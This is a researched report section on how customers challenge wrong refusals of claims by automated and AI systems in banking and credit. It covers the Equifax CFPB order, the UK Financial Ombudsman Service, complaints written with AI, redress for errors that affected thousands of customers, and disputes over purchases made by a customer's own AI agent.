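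In the UK, FCA rules require firms collecting consumer credit debts to suspend recovery when the customer disputes the debt on grounds that may be valid. This is a better test for an automated system than the American deadline, because the customer doesn't have to dispute the debt in the right form within 30 days. But if an AI agent decides which grounds "may be valid" by checking the firm's own ledger, it will reject disputes from customers whose payments are missing from it. It is safer to suspend recovery automatically whenever a customer claims to have paid, and to have a person decide when it can resume.

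### Disputes between businesses

Very little independent research shows how well AI evaluates disputed invoices and deductions between businesses. These disputes are usually private, and the companies settle them by contract or bargaining. Consumer law mostly doesn't apply, and no regulator collects the results the way the CFPB could for Bank of America's claims.

Bargaining power also makes the outcomes hard to interpret. A small supplier may accept a supermarket's unfounded $540 deduction for broken chairs because it wants next year's order. An AI system trained on those past resolutions would learn to treat the supermarket's deductions as valid even when they are unfounded.

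Most of the available numbers come from vendors. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes agents that match payments (including partial ones), invoices and credit notes, and reports an 80% reduction in manual matching effort. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the matches are.

The accounting software company DualEntry tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, including accounts receivable, and reported accuracy of 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In a later round, reported in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, no model passed 85%. Digits, another vendor, reported in 2025 that no general-purpose model reached 70% at classifying transactions, and later reported 87% for the best model with extra instructions and context. Both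 companies have a reason to publish scores high enough to make AI attractive but low enough to leave room for their own products. The upward trend is believable, since independent tests of agents show it too.

None of these scores measures how often an AI agent wrongly denies deductions. A seller could estimate its own agent's rate by taking a random sample of refused deductions and asking the warehouse, the carrier and the buyer what happened to the goods. The seller would probably learn more from 200 such checks than from any published ranking, and it might find that some customers it considered difficult had made valid claims.

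## How can a customer challenge a decision and get an error put right?

A firm that reopens its own refusals can correct a mistake before the customer objects. Otherwise, the customer has to challenge the decision. To do that, they need to know the firm has made a decision, understand the reason well enough to answer it, reach someone who can change the decision, and get that person to look at the evidence afresh. If the firm still refuses, they need someone outside it to appeal to.

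A firm can do fairly well at every step and still leave most of its wrong refusals uncorrected. For example, if 80% of wrongly refused customers get through each of the first four steps, only 41% get a proper review.

### From a refusal to a second look

One of the hypothetical loan applications published by Contestability shows how a specific reason for refusal can help a customer correct an error. Mei Lau earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing contract, which together meet the loan's HK$30,000 income requirement. The bank's AI agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses her. Because the refusal notice states how the agent classified the payments, she can explain what they really are. If the notice had given only low income as the reason, she might have sent more payslips, which would have confirmed her salary but not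 corrected the mistake.

A reviewer then reads Mei's bank statements and contract and withdraws the reason for the refusal. This takes only ordinary records, and nobody has to explain how the model works. But the bank still hasn't decided whether to lend. Contestability therefore recommends recording separately whether the bank has answered the objection, whether its original reason still stands, and what it has decided. A bank that recorded only "complaint upheld" could close the file while Mei was still waiting for a decision on her loan. The proposal is sensible, though no bank has tested it.

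Many customers in the EU and UK have a legal right to human review, but a reviewer who reruns the same software on the same data will get the same answer. The review therefore has to start with what the customer says is wrong or missing.

Banks can also ask for too much evidence. In 2024 it emerged that Starling, a British bank, had blocked a customer's genuine €15,000 transfer as a suspected scam, according to The Conversation's *Will AI really make banking better for customers?* (2026). When he resisted handing over private correspondence and other evidence, Starling froze his account. It later apologised and accepted that it had gone too far. Starling had some reason to be suspicious, because scam victims often insist that a payment is genuine. But reluctance to share private messages is weak evidence of fraud, and freezing an honest customer's account makes it harder for him to keep arguing.

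### When a chatbot stands in the way

In a June 2023 report on chatbots in consumer finance, the CFPB estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Some customers got stuck in loops of repetitive, unhelpful answers and couldn't reach a person. The CFPB also warned that a chatbot might not recognise when someone was using a legal right, such as the right to dispute a payment. Many chatbots of that period followed fixed menus or looked for keywords, so they could fail when a customer used an unexpected phrase. The report drew on customers' complaints, which are better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they fail.

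Language models understand customers much better, but banks' chatbots still make strange mistakes. Virgin Money apologised in January 2025 after its chatbot appeared to object to the word "virgin" in a question about savings accounts. The Conversation also reports that NatWest says the generative AI version of its assistant, Cora+, has improved customer satisfaction and reduced the need for staff to step in. This may help people who want to check a balance, but to show that it helps people contesting a refusal, NatWest would need to report how many of them asked for a person, how many reached one, and whether that person could change the decision.

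A chatbot could make challenges easier if the bank let it open a case. Bank of America told its Californian benefit-card customers that representatives were available 24 hours a day to help investigate transactions, but according to the CFPB, the only team that could take their claims by phone closed at night and on Sundays. A chatbot could have recorded a theft at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, given the customer a reference number and started the legal deadline. The customer would still have needed to speak to a person later, but wouldn't have had to spend hours on hold to report the theft.

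### How a credit-report dispute repeats the error

Credit bureaus collect records from lenders and sell them as credit reports, which other lenders, landlords and employers use. In the United States, a customer who finds an error can dispute it with the bureau, which generally has 30 days to investigate. Equifax, one of the three big bureaus, handles about 765,000 disputes a month. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described Equifax's dispute process in a January 2025 order, which Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

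Suppose a customer tells Equifax that a loan belongs to her ex-husband and encloses a letter from the lender. Equifax reduces the dispute to one or two numeric codes, sometimes adds a short description, and sends it to the lender with any documents it has accepted. The lender checks its records and sends back a two-digit code confirming, changing or deleting the entry. If the mistake is in those records, the lender will probably confirm it. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the lender's answer without review in the vast majority of disputes, even when the customer's documents contradicted it.

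Equifax's dispute process was almost entirely automated, using codes and fixed rules rather than a language model. The descriptions customers could choose from on the website matched less than a quarter of the available codes. Equifax could reject a reliable document because it showed only part of an account number, and its staff didn't review most documents that customers sent online. Chi Chi Wu, a consumer advocate quoted in WTOP's *Equifax Ordered to Pay $15 Million* (2025), calls the result "parroting" because the bureau repeats whatever the lender replies.

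If a customer disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. This could happen even to a customer whose good evidence Equifax had ignored twice. A deleted entry could also return when a lender sold the debt to a new collector, because Equifax's matching rules didn't recognise the entry under the collector's name. Equifax had no code for disputes saying that an entry had already been deleted.

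Equifax's result letters were also confusing. In some, the company told customers both that it had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 customers got letters telling them that an investigation was still under way when it had finished.

A separate $30 million settlement covers disputes over *hard inquiries*, records that a lender has looked at someone's credit file. Gendron (2026), in *Do you qualify for a payment*, a guide for claimants, describes customers who wrote to tell Equifax that an inquiry wasn't theirs or that they hadn't authorised it. Equifax coded these disputes 001 or 383 and sent a form letter calling inquiries "a factual record of file access". That could be true without resolving the dispute, because a lender may have opened the file after a thief applied in the customer's name. Equifax denies wrongdoing,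 and the final court hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

The problem extends beyond Equifax. ProPublica (2026) reported on Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that she didn't owe it. She disputed the debt twice with the three big bureaus and then complained through the CFPB, and all three replied that they had verified it as hers. When she sent another dispute by certified mail, TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the letter came from her. She sued all three in January 2026.

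TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item. Software presumably handled many items without them, which would have left more time for the rest. The company told ProPublica that it has since added staff.

### What happened after the Equifax order

The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million and ordered it to change most of this process. Equifax must show online customers all the dispute codes, tell them what evidence would help, and check lenders' answers for contradictions. Before it sides against a customer in a repeat dispute, it must review the earlier ones to see what went wrong. It must also track which lenders seem to confirm their own records without investigating. This last measure is especially useful because thousands of disputes, taken together, can provide evidence that a lender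 is careless.

The Equifax order appears to remain in force, since the CFPB's page on the case, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), mentions no termination. But the agency ended a 2023 order against TransUnion over credit freezes three years early, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*.

ProPublica compared how often the bureaus resolved complaints sent through the CFPB in the customer's favour.

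| Bureau | CFPB action over its handling of disputes | Complaints resolved in the customer's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Binding order since January 2025 | No similar decline |
| TransUnion | Approved in July 2024 but never brought | About half as often by October 2025 |
| Experian | Lawsuit, still active in early 2026 | Nearly 20% in 2024, less than 1% in 2025 |

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge bad entries. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. But a rise in illegitimate complaints doesn't easily explain why Equifax held up when the other two bureaus didn't. TransUnion's further explanation is that it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel.

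The comparison suggests that binding supervision helps, but it covers only three companies, and the Equifax order doesn't specifically mention complaints sent through the CFPB. A high relief rate also doesn't show that a bureau's records are accurate, since the bureau could raise that rate by deleting debts customers really owe. Experian's figures are the most discouraging because its relief rate fell sharply while the CFPB was still suing it.

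The CFPB has added notices to its complaint site warning people that companies might ignore their complaints if they haven't first disputed the error with the credit bureau. The notices could filter out some abuse, but they also steer customers back to the credit bureaus' own dispute systems, and the bureaus don't publish how often those systems correct an error.

### An appeal outside the firm

The CFPB passes complaints to companies and publishes how they respond, but it doesn't decide who is right. British customers have a stronger option, the Financial Ombudsman Service. It is free for consumers, and Parliament created it under a law passed in 2000 as a quicker alternative to the courts.

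The customer complains to the firm first, and the firm generally has eight weeks to give its final answer. If the customer is still unhappy, they normally have six months to go to the ombudsman. A caseworker looks at the evidence from both sides and gives an initial assessment. If either side rejects it, an ombudsman makes a final decision on what is fair and reasonable. That decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A customer who rejects it can still go to court.

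An ombudsman can provide the fresh look that a bank's own review may lack. To investigate a decision made by an AI agent, the caseworker needs the data the agent used, the action log, the messages to the customer and the version of the system in use at the time. If the agent refused a claim in March and the case reaches the ombudsman in July, the bank may have changed the model, its instructions or both, so rerunning the claim may only show what the new system does.

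In its February 2026 response to the Mills Review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) asked for clarity on what records firms should keep and how customers should reach a person. It wanted the FCA to make clear that it expects firms to explain to both the ombudsman and the customer how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wanted firms to show that their automated sorting of cases identifies vulnerable customers rather than filtering them out.

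The ombudsman was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. That may mean the systems work well, but a customer an AI agent turns down will probably complain about the missing $100 and may not know that AI was involved.

In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026) says people will still make the ombudsman's decisions, although its staff use AI to understand cases faster. The UK government is also changing the framework the ombudsman works in. Its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) aims to stop the ombudsman from acting as a "quasi-regulator" and to bring it into line with the FCA. There is a reasonable case for leaving general rules to the FCA, but if a complaint exposes a faulty system, the FCA has to hear about it and act. Otherwise, the firm could pay the customer who complained and keep refusing others affected by the same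 fault.

### Customers who complain with AI

Customers now use language models to write many of these complaints. Shin, Kim and Shin (2023), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, ran a commercial AI detector on more than 1.1 million complaints to the CFPB. The detector flagged almost none as AI-written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 9.8% by March 2024.

Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief, such as money or a corrected record, in 49.3% of those that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably human-written. People who use AI may differ in other ways that help them win, and Shin and colleagues accept that their statistical adjustments can't rule this out. In their controlled experiments, polishing a complaint with a language model made a favourable response more likely.

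Early adoption of AI writing tools was fastest in areas where more people had limited English. A bank that discards complaints because they look AI-written could therefore turn away some of the customers who most need help writing one.

If companies respond better to a well-written complaint, they have probably been underpaying people who write badly. Letting AI decide would remove some human prejudices, but wording would still matter. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told language models to keep every fact while rewriting real CFPB complaints, each in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then chose no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

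Complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and better-off people got slightly more generous remedies, but the share receiving money never differed by more than half a percentage point. The facts mattered at least 49 times as much as the style. Individual customers have more reason to worry about inconsistency. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, and in one of the comparisons the systems awarded money in only about 9% of cases. Some rewrites accidentally changed a fact, but the inconsistency remained in those that passed a check by two other AI models.

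Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o mini, this cut the education gap by 94% and the social-class gap by 87%, but it did not make individual decisions more stable. With a second system, the gaps reversed in two cases. So a bank could treat groups almost equally and still decide a customer's claim partly by chance. A customer with an AI tool could exploit this by sending the same complaint again in different words.

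AI also makes it easier to write too much. In a small sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI had probably contributed to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. AI made some of these replies clearer, but others cited laws or past decisions that don't exist, which caseworkers then had to check. Some professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of a customer's award, sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages.

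Complaints bodies elsewhere report similar problems. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that complaints to Australia's financial complaints authority rose 23% year on year in the first three months of 2026, to over 30,000. *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* (Wagiet, 2026) identifies false information that looks factual as the main problem there. AI probably adds to the volume by making complaints easier to write, but these figures don't separate its effects from those of credit repair firms, social media advice or worse service.

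Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* advises people to learn their rights from a reputable source before asking a chatbot to draft anything. Firms should not dismiss a complaint just because it cites a regulation that doesn't exist, since the customer may still have valid evidence, such as a receipt.

### Repairing an error that affected thousands

Individual challenges are a slow way to deal with a faulty system, because every customer has to discover the same mistake. Once the firm knows about the mistake, it should stop the system, or at least stop it from refusing anyone, and save the records before engineers change them. The firm then has to find everyone affected, including people who never complained.

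Wrong refusals are harder to find when an AI agent made them than when a fixed rule did. Suppose a faulty version of an agent refused 6,000 claims in July, and investigators find that 30 of a random sample of 300 were wrongly refused. The firm expects about 600 wrong refusals in total but doesn't know which they are. Investigating all 6,000 at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or $80,000 at $40 an hour. If the claims were for $10 each, paying them all would cost less, at $60,000. Above about $15 a claim, it would cost less to investigate and pay only the claims that were wrongly refused.

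The firm also has to work out what each person lost. The CFPB required Bank of America to pay redress in three layers after its automatic filter wrongly refused claims and froze accounts. Here is how they might apply to a hypothetical customer who lost $1,000 to a thief and another $1,500 in fees and moving costs because of the freeze.

| Layer | How the customer gets it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
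| The disputed sum | The bank works it out from its records | $1,000 |
| A lump sum for consequential harm | The bank applies a formula | $300 |
| Individual review | The customer sends evidence of larger losses to an independent administrator | $1,200 |

The lump sum spares people from proving every late fee, and the individual review allows for harm such as an eviction, which no standard payment would cover. The CFPB told the bank to propose a method for setting the lump sum and reserved the right to object. It also defined consequential harm as financial, so the payment doesn't obviously cover the hours customers spent on hold.

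The bank had to include people who no longer had an active card account. If a letter came back or a customer didn't cash the cheque, it had to keep trying for 360 days to find a current address. It couldn't make customers give up legal rights in exchange for the money, so they could take it and still sue.

Many American lawsuits end with a fund that people have to claim from, which works much less well. In the $30 million Equifax settlement, lawyers' fees, expenses and awards to the lead plaintiffs could take about $10.3 million. That would leave $19.7 million before administration costs for about 3 million people, or less than $7 each. Gendron gives estimated payments of $100 to $400. Even at $100 each, the fund would run out after about 197,000 claims, so payments that large are possible only if fewer than 7% of those eligible get anything.

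Equifax is also paying $100 million over a 2022 coding error that made its software calculate credit scores from the wrong date. Its own analysis found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low. The settlement covers around 4 million people (Manins, 2026, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*). At the end of November, millions of them had four weeks left to claim (Hurley, 2026, *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement*). A claims process makes sense when only the customer knows about a loss, but a company that can identify the people it scored wrongly has less excuse for making them fill in a form to get a basic payment.

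Fixing a software error doesn't repair the records it has already damaged. In March 2022 another Equifax coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. The company fixed the code in April, but the CFPB found that it didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, Equifax found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since 2020. A bank that has reported a false debt likewise has to correct the entry at every credit bureau and tell any collector that has bought the debt.

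A thorough review will also find money that was granted by mistake. Taking it back from customers who have already spent it can do new harm, as happened when Bank of America reversed credits it had called permanent. Unless there was fraud, the firm should usually bear the cost of its mistake.

Finally, the firm has to fix the cause, then check the fix by running the old cases through the corrected system and investigating a fresh sample. The software may not be the only cause. The CFPB barred Bank of America from relying solely on an automated filter to refuse benefit-card claims, and also made it assess how the programme would cope with another surge in customers.

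### When the customer's own agent pays

A newer kind of dispute involves purchases made by a customer's own AI agent. Suppose someone tells their agent to book a hotel in Rome for up to $200, and it buys a non-refundable room for $190 in the wrong month. The customer authorized the spending but didn't want that room. If the agent had spent $400, it would have broken a clear limit. If a fake hotel site had tricked the agent, the customer would be the victim of a scam they never saw.

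Chargeback rules assume that a person decided to buy something, so the bank asks what the cardholder chose. Chargebacks911, a company that sells dispute software, warns that card networks are launching payments by AI agents without settling how disputes over them will work, The Paypers reports. Fraud systems were trained on human behaviour, such as shopping habits and the devices people use, so an agent's steady, methodical behaviour may look suspicious even when the purchase is genuine.

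Chargebacks911 recommends recording, when the customer gives the agent a task, what the customer has authorised. For the hotel, the record might include the city, the dates, the $200 limit and whether the room must be refundable. Ordinary software could then compare the booking with the instructions. This is good advice, even though the company has a product to sell. It won't help if the customer never mentioned the dates.

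American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, so customers who use those agents know who will pay for a mistake. The promise also gives American Express a reason to be careful about which agents it registers. Customers who use an unregistered agent can't rely on it.

Major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect the matter to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. The banks' security concern is legitimate, since an agent with a customer's password could empty the account. A ban could also help a bank argue that a customer who shared the password anyway should bear the loss, though there is little public evidence so far that banks have refused claims for this reason.

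In the US, a bank would have some support for arguing that a customer authorised a payment made by their AI agent. Under Regulation E, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. But an AI agent isn't a person, and courts would have to decide whether to treat it like a friend who borrowed the customer's card, as the customer's tool, or as the responsibility of the company that runs it. A bank can't settle this in its terms, because customers can't sign away their rights under the law, and carelessness alone doesn't increase their liability for unauthorised payments.

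The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked for clarity on disputes in which a customer's AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot and no human takes part. If the agent accepts $20 to close a $100 claim, the bank will record the case as settled, and the customer may not learn of the settlement until they ask about the remaining $80.
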